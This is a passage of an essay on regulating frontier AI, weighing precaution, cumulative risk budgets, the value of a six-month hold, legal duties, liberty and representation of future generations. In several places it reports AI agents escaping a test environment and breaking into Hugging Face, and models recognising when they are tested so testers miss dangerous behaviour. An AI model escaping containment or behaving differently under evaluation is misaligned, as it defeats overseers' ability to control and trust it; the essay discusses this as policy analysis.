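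Precise versions of the principle can also conflict with other rules of rational choice. Stewart (2024), in *Deep Uncertainty and Incommensurability*, extends an earlier proof of this by the philosopher Martin Peterson. Suppose two plans for releasing a model carry the same small risk of catastrophe, but one is more likely to lead to a cure for cancer. One formal version of the principle treats both plans as acceptable because their risks are equal, yet surely only the plan more likely to lead to a cure is acceptable. Stewart shows that the conflict remains even if people cannot compare every probability or value. A regulator can avoid it by choosing between equally risky plans on other grounds, as Stewart accepts a defender of precaution might argue, but he also proves a conflict for a version to which that reply does not apply. These results are a good reason not to write a precautionary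 formula into law as if it could replace judgement, but they do not show that holding back a particular release would be irrational.

### A hundred small risks

Suppose the regulator adopts a simple threshold and blocks any release that adds at least 1 per cent to the risk of catastrophe. Developers then bring her 100 models, one after another, each of which adds 0.1 per cent. She approves them all. If the risks are independent, the chance that at least one model causes a catastrophe is:

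1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.095

That is about 9.5 per cent, more than nine times what would have made her block a single release.

Thoma (2022) argues in *Time for caution* that this is a general difficulty for precautionary principles. Risks that are grave and likely enough to call for precaution usually build up over time, so to work, a principle has to constrain a whole series of decisions. Kate Vredenburgh applies the point to AI in her 2025 reply to *AI Survival Stories*. Someone who considers a single release sees a tiny risk and substantial benefits and will probably go ahead, while someone who considers all the releases together will probably be cautious. Nothing in the precautionary principle determines which scope is right.

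The obvious remedy is a limit on the total risk, but it would be hard to enforce. In this example, the eleventh release takes the total past 1 per cent. Its developer will object that the model is no more dangerous than the first ten, and that if nothing went wrong with those, only the next 0.1 per cent matters. A regulator who accepts this argument once will have to accept it for every later release. She also cannot measure a risk of catastrophe to a tenth of a percentage point, so no release will clearly cross the limit. Thoma concludes that a principle covering many decisions can itself encourage procrastination.

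A risk budget for a fixed period would make procrastination harder. If the regulator allowed 0.5 per cent a year, five of these releases would almost exhaust it, and she could give priority to developers with more useful models or better safeguards. The amount would be somewhat arbitrary, as speed limits are. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, has proposed a monthly cap, for example 1 per cent, on the existential risk that each company may create. The economist Li Gan (2026) points out in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* that such monthly risks add up. A company that used its whole allowance would create a risk of about 11 per cent in a year. Three such companies would create a combined risk of about 30 per cent if the risks were independent.

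Gradual damage is harder to plan for because no single release causes it. Vredenburgh compares it with the weakening of the banking system before a financial crisis. Over decades of deregulation, banks held less and less cash in reserve, but as long as an overstretched bank could borrow from others, no failure was bad enough to prompt stricter rules. Central banks now run stress tests, which estimate how a bank would cope with a sudden shock. Vredenburgh would like regulators to measure society's vulnerability to AI similarly, though she admits that someone still has to develop the methods.

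She doubts that politicians will choose the wider scope, given their record on climate change. If she is right, an accident may be more likely than reflection to bring about a ban, as Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne suggest. But a regulator who kept the rules loose in the hope of a useful accident would be using its victims as a mere means to protect others. The regulator would also be relying on luck, since the accident would have to change people's minds without ending humanity.

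### What waiting is worth

A regulator who cannot decide well today may be able to decide better later. Suppose a model has a 95 per cent chance of producing benefits worth 100 and a 5 per cent chance of causing a loss of 1,000. Going ahead at once is worth 45 on average:

0.95 × 100 − 0.05 × 1,000 = 45

Now suppose that waiting six months costs 10. If tests during that time reveal for certain whether the model is dangerous, the regulator will approve it only if it is safe, so she avoids the loss of 1,000:

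0.95 × 100 − 10 = 85

If the tests reveal nothing, she will approve the model anyway and end up with 35, having lost 10 for nothing. Waiting is therefore worthwhile only if the tests have more than a 20 per cent chance of revealing the truth.

| Decision | Average value |
|---|---|
| Go ahead at once | 45 |
| Wait and learn nothing | 35 |
| Wait for a test that catches half of dangerous models and wrongly rejects 20% of safe ones | 41 |
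| Wait for a test that catches half of dangerous models and wrongly rejects 10% of safe ones | 50.5 |
| Wait while safety work cuts the chance of disaster from 5% to 3% | 57 |
| Wait and learn the truth | 85 |
| Go ahead at once, if regulators can withdraw a dangerous model after a loss of 100 | 90 |

An imperfect test can justify the wait, but false alarms matter because most models in this example are safe. Waiting that reveals nothing can also be worthwhile if the developer uses the time to make its model safer.

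The figures are invented, and for extinction a loss of 1,000 is surely too small. If the loss were 2,000, going ahead at once would be worth −5, so the regulator would refuse unless she learned more. A developer with a safe model would then have its own reason to want good tests, because without them it could never release the model.

Before putting a model on hold, a regulator should be able to say which tests will take place, who will run them, and which results would lead her to approve the model or keep it on hold. If no result would change her mind and nobody is working on the model's safety, the hold only delays the model.

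### Learning by using AI

People can also learn about a technology by building and using it. The economist Joshua Gans (2024) examines how fast society should adopt AI when its harms are uncertain, and notes that the threat of legal liability can discourage inventors. In one study he cites, patenting on medical implants fell by 35 per cent after a possible extension of product liability. Economic Policy's *Learning about potential harms from artificial intelligence* summarises his argument that some effects, such as whether AI will replace workers, are hard to assess until people use it in real markets. Slowing AI down would therefore delay this evidence. Gans adds that the argument depends on whether society can reverse the rollout. In the last row of the table, where regulators can withdraw a bad model with little loss, going ahead is worth more than waiting, even if waiting would reveal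 exactly how harmful the model is.

Learning about AI's risks through use is least suitable for the harms that provide the strongest case for a hold, because extinction and lock-in cannot be reversed. A government worried about unemployment could let firms adopt AI and compensate workers later. But if it worried that a model might escape, even one trial could cause irreversible harm.

*Technology Speed Limits* (2026) combines two ways of learning, by waiting and by doing. It treats waiting as undesirable because people are impatient, and learning by doing as risky because the technology is irreversible. Restraint today has option value because people can still stop tomorrow if they learn that going further is too dangerous. The paper defends adaptive speed limits, which allow development to continue at a pace the regulator can revise. These limits work well even if the regulator is wrong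 about what developers want or how they learn.

The same paper says the 2023 open letter calling for a pause on giant AI experiments now seems premature, because more powerful systems had not caused significant harm and people had learned a great deal from building them. The paper appeared in June 2026, the month before OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. Hindsight is also a weak test of whether a pause was justified. A gamble with a 95 per cent chance of success can still be a bad bet, but refusing it will usually look timid afterwards because such gambles usually succeed.

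Acemoglu and Lensman (2024), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, find that when society can learn about a technology's risks over time, it is best to adopt the technology gradually, typically slowly at first and then faster. If the damage would be large and would grow with the technology's productivity, rapid progress is a reason to slow adoption, though many developers argue the opposite. Their model concerns how quickly different sectors of the economy adopt a technology that people might misuse, so it supports limits on using AI in hospitals or banks more directly than a pause on training. Firms that do not bear all the damage they cause will not choose the right pace themselves. Applying the same rule to every sector helps but is generally not enough.

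In *The Precautionary Principle and the Innovation Principle*, a working paper that has not been peer reviewed, Kaivanto (2025) compares the mistake of stopping a safe innovation with that of allowing a harmful one. The regulator should give a red light if the expected loss from wrongly stopping the innovation is small compared with the expected loss from wrongly allowing it, and a green light if it is large by comparison. In between, Kaivanto recommends an amber light, under which the regulator waits and monitors. The regulator can learn more through a sandbox, a trial of limited length and scale. For the riskiest models, a sandbox is safe only if it can contain them, and the agents that attacked Hugging Face had escaped from a test environment.

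### How much six months could achieve

Gan's model shows how much the value of a delay depends on what developers do during it. A government might promise to keep the monthly risk of catastrophe below a ceiling and to delay no stage of AI development by more than a year. It can keep both promises only if safety research is productive enough, and nobody has measured how productive it is.

Without further safety research, the most advanced model in Gan's scenario would be about 57 times as dangerous as the ceiling allows. Researchers would have to halve the danger almost six times. If a developer used all its computing power for safety, each halving would take 2.9 months, and the whole task would take about 17 months. Development would take 18 months at full speed, so a delay of up to a year leaves 30 months for both development and safety research. If safety research were only half as productive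 as Gan assumes, no policy could keep the model under the ceiling without delaying it by more than a year.

By the same figures, a six-month hold would halve the danger about twice, leaving roughly a quarter of it, if the developer used all its computers for safety research. If it used them to serve customers instead, the danger would not fall in this way, and the models already in use would remain as dangerous as before. A regulator who orders a hold without specifying how the computers must be used may therefore reduce the danger very little.

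Gan proposes that a developer first do only safety research, then follow its original schedule after a delay. In his scenario, computing power quadruples every year, so a developer that started a year late could keep to its original pace with an eighth of its computers instead of half, and could leave many of the others on safety research. Even if safety research were only just productive enough for the plan to keep both promises, the chance of catastrophe would be 8 per cent, compared with 75 per cent at full speed. Customers would lose 13 per cent of the value of AI services over five years.

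These percentages are the AI Futures Project's judgements, not measurements, and Gan treats the rival developer only as a deadline. The model is therefore more useful for showing what a regulator would need to find out. Bostrom's argument for pausing late still has some force here, because research may be more productive once researchers can study the real system. But a late pause cannot undo the risks that developers took before it began.

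### How likely a catastrophe is

Experts give very different estimates of the risk from AI. In a survey by Grace and colleagues, *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), the median researcher gave a 5 per cent probability that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly severe and permanent loss of power. In a forecasting tournament described in *Forecasting Existential Risks* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2023), the median AI expert put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 at 3 per cent. Superforecasters, people with an unusually good record of predicting world events, put it at 0.38 per cent. The AI Futures Project uses 75 per cent in a worked example, but that figure is for an irreversible loss of control during a period that begins when AI has fully automated software engineering.

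Druzin, Boute and Ramsden (2025), in *Confronting Catastrophic Risk*, cite a 2022 survey in which over a third of researchers believed that AI could cause a catastrophe this century at least as bad as an all-out nuclear war. The question was whether AI could cause such a catastrophe, so a researcher could agree and still think it very unlikely.

The International AI Safety Report 2026, chaired by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, describes wide disagreement about loss of control over AI. It calls the resulting problem for governments an "evidence dilemma", because early rules may prove useless, while waiting for strong evidence may leave people unprotected. It also warns that models have become better at recognising when they are being tested, so testers may miss dangerous behaviour.

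Capability evaluations provide more direct evidence, but only about what AI systems can do. Since July 2026 it has been clear that AI agents can break into a real company's systems. A catastrophe would also require agents to persist in a harmful aim, safeguards to fail, and people to be unable to regain control in time. Kolt adds that researchers observe only the abilities they test for, so a reassuring result may mean they ran the wrong test.

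New evidence may not bring people's estimates much closer together either. Suppose an incident like the one at Hugging Face is three times as likely if AI is heading for catastrophe as if it is not. Someone who began at 10 per cent should then move to 25 per cent, while someone who began at 1 per cent should move to about 3 per cent.

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor (2024) argue, in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, that governments should not rely on such estimates at all. Like AlgorithmWatch, they regard the estimates as personal judgements, and they add that there is no established theory for calculating the risk. Sunstein has similar doubts and quotes the philosopher Jon Elster, who observed that a political scientist could be persuaded to give a probability that Norway will be a democracy in the year 3000, but that nobody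 would think of acting on it.

Narayanan and Kapoor's objection is very strong against a rule that needs an exact figure, such as a cap of 1 per cent a month. It is weaker against a hold triggered by a test result, because testers can check whether a model breaks into well-defended systems without estimating the chance of extinction. The objection also does not support leaving developers alone, since a government that allows a model must assume that the risk is acceptable.

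Governments can sometimes decide knowing only rough limits on the risk. Sunstein suggests break-even analysis when people can agree on a range of outcomes but not on the probabilities within it. If a technology costs $500 million and its benefits lie somewhere between $600 million and $500 billion, a ban would be a mistake whatever the probabilities. The six-month hold would break even if it cut extinction risk by about 0.04 percentage points, counting only living people and assuming that AI would prevent one death in ten. That is about a tenth of the superforecasters' estimate of 0.38 per cent and less than a hundredth of the researchers' median. A hold that removed a tenth of the risk would roughly break even on the lower estimate and be clearly worthwhile on the higher one. Someone who thinks 0.38 per cent is far too high will not accept this, but for everyone else the main uncertainty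 is whether six months could remove a tenth of the risk.

### A legal duty to act

Druzin and colleagues argue that governments already have a duty under international law to reduce the risk of extinction from AI. They regard the precautionary principle as a general principle of international law, no longer confined to the environment. They combine it with the right to life in human rights law, which can require a state to protect people as well as refrain from killing them. In their view, a state that does nothing because scientists disagree about AI is violating its duty.

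The first part of this argument is weak. Druzin and colleagues acknowledge that lawyers still debate the principle's exact legal scope. The Rio version concerns the environment and rules out only one reason for postponing cost-effective measures, so deriving a positive duty to regulate AI from it is a considerable step. Druzin and colleagues also rely on general agreement that the risk is above zero. But countless imaginary disasters also carry a risk above zero, and a court would need some test of plausibility to avoid requiring states to prevent them all.

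The argument therefore has to rest mainly on the right to life. This is a better basis because an AI that ended humanity would kill everyone alive, and states already recognise a duty to protect people's lives. A court would still have to decide whether the danger is foreseeable enough to trigger that duty, given that experts' estimates of its probability range from well under 1 per cent to 75 per cent.

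Even a successful claim based on a duty to future generations might not require a pause in AI training. A state could argue that it had met its duty by making developers report incidents and submit to audits, and a judge would have little basis for ordering it to impose a six-month pause instead. The duty also would not let a government take any precaution it chose, since European Union law and trade law both attach conditions to precautionary measures. If the claim failed, states could still choose to regulate AI under their ordinary powers.

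The right to life most clearly protects people who are already alive, so a citizen could invoke it to demand protection from AI without mentioning future generations. It is much less clear whether the right protects people who have not been born. Even if it does, it would do little for someone in 2200 whose government kept her fed and safe but could never be removed.

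## May a government restrict people today for the sake of people not yet born?

People have many moral duties that no government should enforce. A man who never visits the aunt who raised him behaves badly, but the police should not force him to visit her. Duties to future generations could be of this kind. Even if AI developers owe some care to people born in 2200, it takes a further argument to show that a regulator may impose a six-month hold to make them careful.

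Coercion needs its own justification because it overrides people's judgement, and developers may honestly disagree with the regulator about the danger. Taxation is one of the easier kinds to justify. Governments already tax people to pay for foreign aid, so even Beckerman and Pasek, who treat concern for the unborn as a matter of humanity, could accept taxes that fund safety research. An order to stop AI development is more intrusive because it forbids particular people to use their own computers for previously lawful work. Supporters of such an order can appeal to the harm AI might do, the risk it imposes on people who never agreed to it, or the freedom that later people could lose.

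### Harm to people born later

In *On Liberty* (1859), John Stuart Mill argued that a government may restrict someone against his will only to prevent harm to other people. This harm principle does not require the victims to be alive at the time of the dangerous act. If the police catch someone planting a bomb that will go off in two hundred years, they may surely stop him, even though all his victims are unborn.

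The harm principle is harder to apply to training a model. The bomb will explode unless someone intervenes, and it has no good use. Training hurts nobody by itself, and harm would follow only if the model was dangerous, the safeguards failed and perhaps someone misused it. The principle can cover conduct that is merely dangerous, such as drunk driving. But if governments could forbid anything that might contribute to harm two centuries later, people would be free to do almost nothing. So the harm has to be serious, and the developer has to be able to foresee it.

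Mill's discussion of poisons suggests how a government might respond when something dangerous also has good uses. He opposed banning poisons or demanding a doctor's certificate for every sale, but he accepted requiring warning labels and requiring sellers to record who bought the poison and why. Disclosure requirements for AI developers are similar. Ordering a developer to stop would need stronger evidence, such as a test showing that a model can break into well-defended systems.

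The non-identity problem also limits this argument. The harm principle clearly supports a hold that prevents extinction, but mostly for the sake of people already alive. It supports a hold to prevent lock-in for the sake of the unborn only if we accept a disputed account of harm, such as the threshold account.

Even then, the principle permits a restriction without requiring one. Mill pointed out that the state should usually let a successful business harm its competitors, because society gains from competition. A regulator would still have to weigh what users lose during the hold. If a patient dies because the hold delayed her medicine by six months, the regulator's order has harmed her.

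### Risk without consent

In *The Freedom of Future People*, the philosopher Andreas Schmidt (2023) gives the example of someone who forces you to play Russian roulette. That person wrongs you even if the chamber turns out to be empty. On this view, a developer who exposes everyone to a grave risk may wrong them even if nothing happens, so the argument fits precaution better than the harm principle does.

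Schmidt borrows the philosopher Maria Paola Ferretti's explanation of this wrong, which is that a person's freedom depends partly on how likely she is to be able to use her options. Suppose a man secretly decides to play Russian roulette on his partner while she sleeps, at some point this year. His decision makes her less free, because she may not live to do what she has planned.

People often impose risks on one another without asking, as when drivers endanger pedestrians or airlines fly over houses. Most of us accept this because the risks are small, the rules require care, and the people at risk benefit from transport too. Some of this applies to AI, since most of the people it endangers could also benefit from new medicines. But if the superforecasters' estimate of a 0.38 per cent chance of extinction by 2100 is about right, the risk is far from small. A developer also gains much more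 from taking the risk than most of the people exposed to it do.

Future people cannot consent to risks taken today, and a rule against imposing any risk on them without consent would forbid building a city. A fairer test is which risks they could reasonably accept. Someone born in 2200 might well accept a small risk in exchange for the cures she would inherit. She has much less reason to accept an additional risk so that those cures arrive in 2035 rather than six months later, because the delay will hardly matter by the time she is born. This argument does not depend on how many future people there will be, because the benefits of speed go almost entirely to people alive now, while later people share the danger.

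The hold also imposes risks on people who have not agreed to them, including patients who may die while they wait. Many people think it is worse to prevent a rescue than to fail to carry one out. A policeman who holds back a lifeguard seems to commit a greater wrong than a passer-by who ignores the drowning man, and a regulator who delays a life-saving model is in the policeman's position. The policeman could defend his decision if the lifeguard was about to drive his truck through a crowd to reach the water. That defence would depend on how likely the lifeguard was to hit someone, so the regulator likewise needs evidence that this particular model is dangerous. A capability trigger provides some of that evidence, though it cannot show that the model would cause a catastrophe.

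### The freedom of future people

Schmidt's own argument starts from the value of freedom. He measures a person's freedom by the options she is actually able to take, so illness and poverty can reduce it as much as laws do. He argues that the usual reasons for valuing freedom also apply to people not yet born, because they too will change their minds, try different ways of living and learn from one another's experiments. Some of these reasons may grow stronger with time, since later people will probably want lives very different from ours.

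He calls the resulting view long-term liberalism. On this view, freedom should be a central goal of institutions and public policy, and policymakers should often be particularly concerned with how their decisions affect freedom in the long term. Protecting future freedom can justify restrictions today, such as limits on greenhouse gas emissions. A dispute about the six-month hold would then be about whose freedom is at stake, and how much of it.

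Schmidt considers the objection that future people are so numerous that their freedom would always outweigh ours, which he calls the Swamping Objection. He replies that what is good for freedom in the long term is usually good for it now. Institutions tend to persist, so a free society today makes a free society later more likely, and a supposedly temporary dictatorship is a poor way to bring about freedom later. He argues that measures against catastrophe usually protect present freedom too, because a pandemic or an AI takeover would take away the options of people alive today. Even before any disaster, lowering the risk makes people more likely to be able to carry out their plans. If Scheffler is right that many projects lose their point without people to come after us, a safer future also makes present options more valuable.

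This reply works better for some kinds of oversight than for others. Schmidt relies on Shulman and Thornley to show that governments can reduce catastrophic risk at a reasonable cost, but their programme funds AI safety research and does not order anyone to stop. Reporting rules and audits also restrict freedom very little. A hold restricts it much more, and Schmidt claims only that present and future freedom typically converge, which allows for exceptions.

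A rough calculation with invented figures shows what is at stake. Suppose the hold deprives everyone of 1 per cent of their options for six months, because AI services are worse than they would have been. That costs each person 0.005 years of full freedom. Suppose also that 3.1 million people die who would otherwise have had ten more years. Spread over 8.2 billion people, this adds about 0.0038 years each. A lock-in that removed half of everyone's options would cost a person with 40 years to live 20 years of full freedom. The hold would then break even if it reduced the chance of lock-in by:

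0.0088 ÷ 20 ≈ 0.00044, or about 0.04 percentage points

| Whose freedom counts | Freedom lost to lock-in, for each person alive today | Break-even cut in the chance of lock-in |
|---|---|---|
| People alive today | 20 years | 0.04 points |
| Everyone who lives in the next 100 years | 50 years | 0.02 points |
| Everyone who lives in the next 1,000 years | 500 years | 0.002 points |

The last two rows assume a constant population. Counting the next century lowers the break-even point by only about half, which supports Schmidt's claim that present and future interests converge. Counting a thousand years lowers it by a factor of more than twenty, which again raises the worry that future people's interests would swamp those of people alive today.

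Schmidt would also give more weight to people who have little freedom. That would favor the subjects of a permanent dictatorship, but it could also favor poor and sick people waiting for better medicine. He thinks respect for persons requires that everyone, including people born later, have enough freedom. This supports action against lock-in much more strongly than action against extinction, because he assumes that respect gives nobody a reason to create free people.

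The hold could also make lock-in more likely. Schmidt mentions the economist Bryan Caplan's concern that centralising political power worldwide would increase the risk of permanent totalitarian rule. A global hold would need an authority able to enforce it, and long-term liberals would have to weigh that danger too.

### Objections from liberty and innovation

The developer's liberty hardly counts in that calculation. If the hold took away a tenth of the options of 5,000 employees for six months, they would lose a combined 250 years of freedom, compared with about 72 million years for everyone else. A libertarian would object to adding up freedom for exactly this reason. On a rights-based view, a company may use its own property as it likes unless it violates someone's rights, and the state may not override that right merely because this would increase total freedom. Schmidt sets such theories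 aside, so his argument does not answer them.

Libertarians can accept some limits on the risks that developers take. In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), Robert Nozick argued that people may prohibit an activity that is too dangerous to others, but must sometimes compensate those whom the prohibition puts at a disadvantage. For example, people who forbid an epileptic to drive owe him something, perhaps the cost of taxis, because driving is an ordinary part of life. They would owe nothing to a man they stopped from playing Russian roulette with strangers. Training a frontier model is less ordinary than driving, but it has a purpose, unlike Russian roulette, and most of the models that a cautious trigger would put on hold may be safe. It therefore seems fair for the state to pay at least part of the cost of a hold when tests find nothing wrong.

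Many libertarians would prefer to let developers proceed and make them pay for any damage. Liability works when the victim can sue, as a hacked company can, but after extinction nobody would be left to bring a suit, and after lock-in the new rulers would control the courts. Insurance could extend liability to larger accidents, but no insurer could cover extinction.

Supporters of innovation can also draw on Schmidt's view that industrialisation greatly expanded people's freedom, and that AI could expand it again by reducing disease and relieving people of work they do not want to do. If technology is a main source of freedom, repeatedly delaying it could harm later generations far more than delaying one medicine would. A single six-month hold would do little of this harm, so the argument is much stronger against a series of holds, or against a regulator whose caution drives researchers out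 of the field.

### The German climate order

In 2021 Germany's Federal Constitutional Court had to decide whether a law could violate people's freedom by putting off restrictions. The Federal Climate Change Act of 2019 required Germany to cut its greenhouse gas emissions by at least 55 per cent from their 1990 level by 2030, and set annual limits until then. It required the government to decide in 2025 what the limits after 2030 would be. The challengers included German minors, residents of the islands and the coast, and people in Bangladesh and Nepal. They said the cuts were too small to keep global warming to 1.5°C, and that the state was therefore failing to protect their lives, health and property.

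In the Federal Constitutional Court's *Order of the First Senate of 24 March 2021* (2021), the judges rejected most of this. Legislators have wide discretion in how they protect people, and Germany had joined the Paris Agreement, set targets and could adapt to some of the warming. The complaints from Bangladesh and Nepal failed, and two environmental associations had no standing to complain at all. But the judges accepted an argument about freedom:

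1. Carbon dioxide stays in the atmosphere, and nobody yet knows how to remove it on a large scale.
2. The constitution obliges the state to act on climate change, and parliament had defined the goal as keeping warming well below 2°C and preferably to 1.5°C.
3. Germany therefore has a limited carbon budget. An official advisory council put it at 6.7 gigatonnes from 2020, for a 67 per cent chance of keeping warming to 1.75°C.
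4. The Act allowed just over 6 gigatonnes of carbon dioxide by 2030. The remainder would barely last another year.
5. Almost everything people do causes emissions, so the state might then have to restrict their lives suddenly and severely.

The generous limits before 2030 therefore already reduced people's freedom after 2030. The judges held that one generation may not use up most of the budget while making only a small share of the cuts and leaving drastic ones to later generations.

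The judges reached this conclusion although the carbon budget was very uncertain. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) estimated that the world could emit another 420 gigatonnes of CO2 from 2018 and have a 67 per cent chance of staying within 1.5°C. Uncertainty about how the climate responds could change that figure by 400 gigatonnes in either direction. The judges would not rule that the Act allowed too many emissions when the figures were so uncertain, but they thought the risk of severe restrictions later was great enough to require precautions.

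The court's order was modest. It gave parliament until 31 December 2022 to set out how the targets would develop after 2030, and it left the existing limits in force. The court's summary, *Constitutional complaints against the Federal Climate Change Act partially successful* (2021), explains that a single new plan in 2025 was not enough, and that parliament itself had to set at least the size of the later limits or detailed criteria for them.

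The complainants in the German climate case relied on their own rights, and the Federal Constitutional Court stated that people who are not yet born do not hold fundamental rights. The state does have a duty to protect future generations, but it is an "objective" duty, which binds the state without giving any unborn person an enforceable right. Schmidl's claim in *No more procrastination on climate change, says German Constitutional Court* that the court agreed the Act violated the rights of future generations therefore contradicts the order. Krämer-Hoppe (2021), in *The Climate Protection Order of the Federal Constitutional Court of Germany*, describes the "intertemporal guarantee of freedom" as a new dimension of human rights. It was new in that living people could object now to restrictions they would face years later.

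### Where the comparison with AI breaks down

A teenager could try a similar complaint about AI. Suppose a law let developers train ever more capable models until 2030 but set no rules for the years after that. If the models then proved dangerous, the government might have to shut down services that hospitals and schools had come to depend on. Without mentioning the unborn, the teenager could argue that parliament should have planned a less disruptive approach.

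The case for restricting AI for the sake of future people would be much weaker than the climate case, because AI has no equivalent of the carbon budget. A tonne of carbon dioxide has much the same effect whoever emits it, and warming is roughly proportional to total emissions. Two models trained with the same amount of computation, however, may carry very different risks, and a safe model does not use up anyone's allowance. A regulator could set a yearly limit on catastrophic risk, but would have to base it on personal judgements.

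The scientific evidence also differs between climate change and AI. Climate scientists disagreed about the size of the carbon budget but not about how emissions cause warming. The Federal Constitutional Court relied on the IPCC's quality checks and said that legislators must take into account even indications of serious or irreversible environmental harm, if they are sufficiently reliable. The break-in at Hugging Face is a reliable indication that agents can escape from a test environment, but no comparable evidence shows that AI will end humanity or make a government permanent.

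The German judges could also rely on Article 20a of the constitution, which requires the state to protect the environment, partly for the sake of later generations. That article would legally require harsher restrictions as the budget ran out. A court hearing a case about AI would have to start from more general rights, such as the right to life, where legislators have more discretion.

Foreign competition also affects climate policy and AI policy differently. The court held that Germany must do its share to cut carbon dioxide emissions, even though it produces only about 2 per cent of the world's total. A German cut generally helps even if other countries do nothing, but a hold on frontier AI in one country might make things worse if a less careful developer elsewhere took the lead.

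Even if the analogy between climate and AI were perfect, it would not lead to a six-month hold, because the court made parliament plan ahead and did not order any company to stop emitting. Its reasoning about time is more useful to supporters of early, mild oversight. If reporting rules and audits today make a sudden shutdown less likely in ten years, they protect the freedom of the people who build and use AI as well as everyone else's.

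### What international documents say

The *Maastricht Principles on the Human Rights of Future Generations* (2023) go further than the German judges. Under their preamble, quoted in PILA's *Signatories adopt the Maastricht Principles on the Human Rights of Future Generations* (2023), human rights belong to "both present and future generations". Nearly sixty legal and human rights experts supported the Principles, according to GI-ESCR, a human rights organisation. The signatories include current and former UN Special Rapporteurs, but no state adopted the text, so it is not binding on any state.

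The drafters present the Principles as a clarification of existing law. That is a bold claim, because two years earlier one of Europe's leading constitutional courts had denied that people not yet born hold rights under its own constitution. The Principles may still have influence. Maastricht University's *Maastricht principles and guidelines* notes that courts and treaty bodies have used earlier texts of this kind as a reference point. An opinion piece in the Daily Maverick lists "inadequately controlled new technologies" among the threats that concern supporters of the Principles. Those technologies could clearly include AI, but this general concern is much less specific than a rule about training models.

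Rights for future generations could also justify restrictions unrelated to safety. OpenGlobalRights' *The Maastricht Principles* warns that people might misuse such rights to undermine the reproductive autonomy of women and girls, and says the drafters included an explicit safeguard against this. The same danger exists whenever a government restricts living people on behalf of future people, who cannot contradict it.

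Governments adopted the UN Declaration on Future Generations in September 2024, as an annex to the Pact for the Future. Hale, Moorhouse and colleagues had proposed in *Toward a Declaration on Future Generations* (2023) that such a declaration cover emerging technology and existential risk, and noted that about 40 per cent of national constitutions already recognise future people. The adopted Declaration commits governments to take the needs and interests of future generations into account and to manage the risks of new technologies. It is a political commitment and not a treaty, so no court could use it alone to stop a developer.

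In July 2025, the International Court of Justice issued an advisory opinion finding that states have legal duties to prevent significant harm to the climate. The court treated fairness between generations as a guide to interpreting those duties. Advisory opinions do not bind states, but the treaties and customary rules that the court interpreted do. The opinion concerns greenhouse gases, so it could matter for emissions from power stations that supply AI data centres, but it does not deal with loss of control over AI.

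Legal scholars seem to want more protection than these documents provide. In *Protecting Future Generations*, Eric Martínez and Christoph Winter surveyed 516 law professors in the English-speaking world. On average, the professors wanted people living more than a hundred years from now to have over three times as much legal protection as they thought the law now gives those people, or about as much as they thought living people have. They also tended to regard law as one of the more predictable and feasible ways to influence the long-term future. But the professors could favour more protection in a survey without giving anything up, and those who care about future generations may have been more likely to reply. We cannot tell from the results how many of them would let a regulator stop a company's work for six months, or make a patient wait for a drug.

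## Who could speak for future generations, and who would hold them to account?

Someone born in 2200 cannot appoint a representative today, tell her what to ask for, or dismiss her if she does the job badly. Anyone can therefore claim to speak for future generations, who cannot contradict them. In a dispute about the six-month hold, a regulator could say that future people want protection from a dangerous model, and the developer could say that they want its cures as soon as possible.

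A proxy is a person or body appointed to represent people who cannot yet speak for themselves. The law already uses proxies for the unborn on a small scale. When a family wants to change a trust that may benefit grandchildren not yet born, an English court can approve the change on the grandchildren's behalf, generally only if it would benefit them. The judge can safely assume that they would rather inherit more money than less. A proxy in AI policy would have a harder job, because it would have to weigh future people's interest in safety against their interest in what AI could do for them.

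Supporters usually defend such proxies in two ways, according to the Blog of the APA (2025), run by the American Philosophical Association. The first is that a proxy might protect future people's rights and lead to a fairer division of burdens between generations. The second is that it might correct a flaw in how governments make decisions, since today's voters and politicians can neglect people whose basic interests they affect. This second defence is about democratic legitimacy, and political theorists disagree about whether legitimacy applies to the unborn.

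### Representation without consent

The philosopher Axel Gosseries holds that today's decisions govern future people and so ought to be democratically legitimate. But he thinks they cannot be, because future people cannot authorise anything done now. On this view, no proxy could make a long-lasting law fully legitimate.

Beckman (2025) rejects both claims in *Democratic Legitimacy and Decisions for the Future*. He argues that a person can sometimes represent others legitimately, by democratic standards, without their authorisation. He also denies that people govern others whenever they impose burdens on them. A factory that pollutes a river, for example, does not govern the villagers downstream. Nor is a burden necessary, since a law can govern people without burdening them. For Beckman, governing depends on de facto authority, which roughly means that people generally obey. He thinks one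 generation is unlikely ever to have such authority over another. Americans still live under a constitution written in 1787, but living judges apply it and living voters can elect people to amend it.

Lock-in could be an exception. If people alive in 2040 built an AI system that kept enforcing their rules after they died, and nobody could switch it off, they would have something very close to authority over the people of 2200. Beckman may be right about ordinary laws, but Gosseries's worry would apply to lock-in, which is one of the outcomes that supporters of oversight most want to prevent.

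*Democratic Legitimacy, Institutions for Future Generations and the Problem of Constitutional Power* (Beckman, 2023) argues that democratic legitimacy requires people to have both a part in decisions about law and policy and power over the constitution itself. A proxy might give future people a part in those decisions, but the unborn cannot write or amend a constitution. Beckman concludes that full democratic legitimacy between generations is impossible and that justice should guide long-term policy instead.

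Lawrence and Reder (2025), in *The Democratic Ideal and Its Normative Value for Future Generations*, are more hopeful. They rely on the all-affected principle, which says that people affected by a decision should have a role in making it. Because future people are affected, they should have proxies. But if the United States paused AI training, that would also affect a patient in Kenya, who is alive and able to speak but has no vote in American elections. Anyone who uses the principle to appoint a proxy for the unborn has to explain why the patient should not have one too.

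How much this dispute matters depends on what the proxy can do. A proxy who only gives evidence and publishes opinions needs little authority, and a legislature can ignore her. If the proxy could order a developer to stop, she would need authority over the developer, which living voters would have to grant through their legislature, whatever the unborn might have wanted.

### Protecting the power to choose

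Thompson (2010), in *Representing future generations*, would give proxies a narrower role. He starts from what he calls presentism, the tendency of democracies to favour the present over the future. Voters prefer benefits that arrive soon, representatives respond to the people who feel the effects of a law, and politicians want results before they leave office. Thompson also sees a benefit in presentism, because a government that answers to living citizens is less likely to sacrifice them for a distant utopia.

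A proxy who looked after all the interests of later people would have to guess what they will want, so Thompson proposes that the living act as trustees of the democratic process instead. They would make sure that later citizens can still make informed decisions together and hold their officials to account. In the less demanding version, the living must leave later citizens at least as much capacity for this as they have themselves. Thompson compares this to John Locke's rule that someone who takes land must leave enough, and as good, for others. In the more demanding version, the living must give later citizens as much control as they can without reducing their own.

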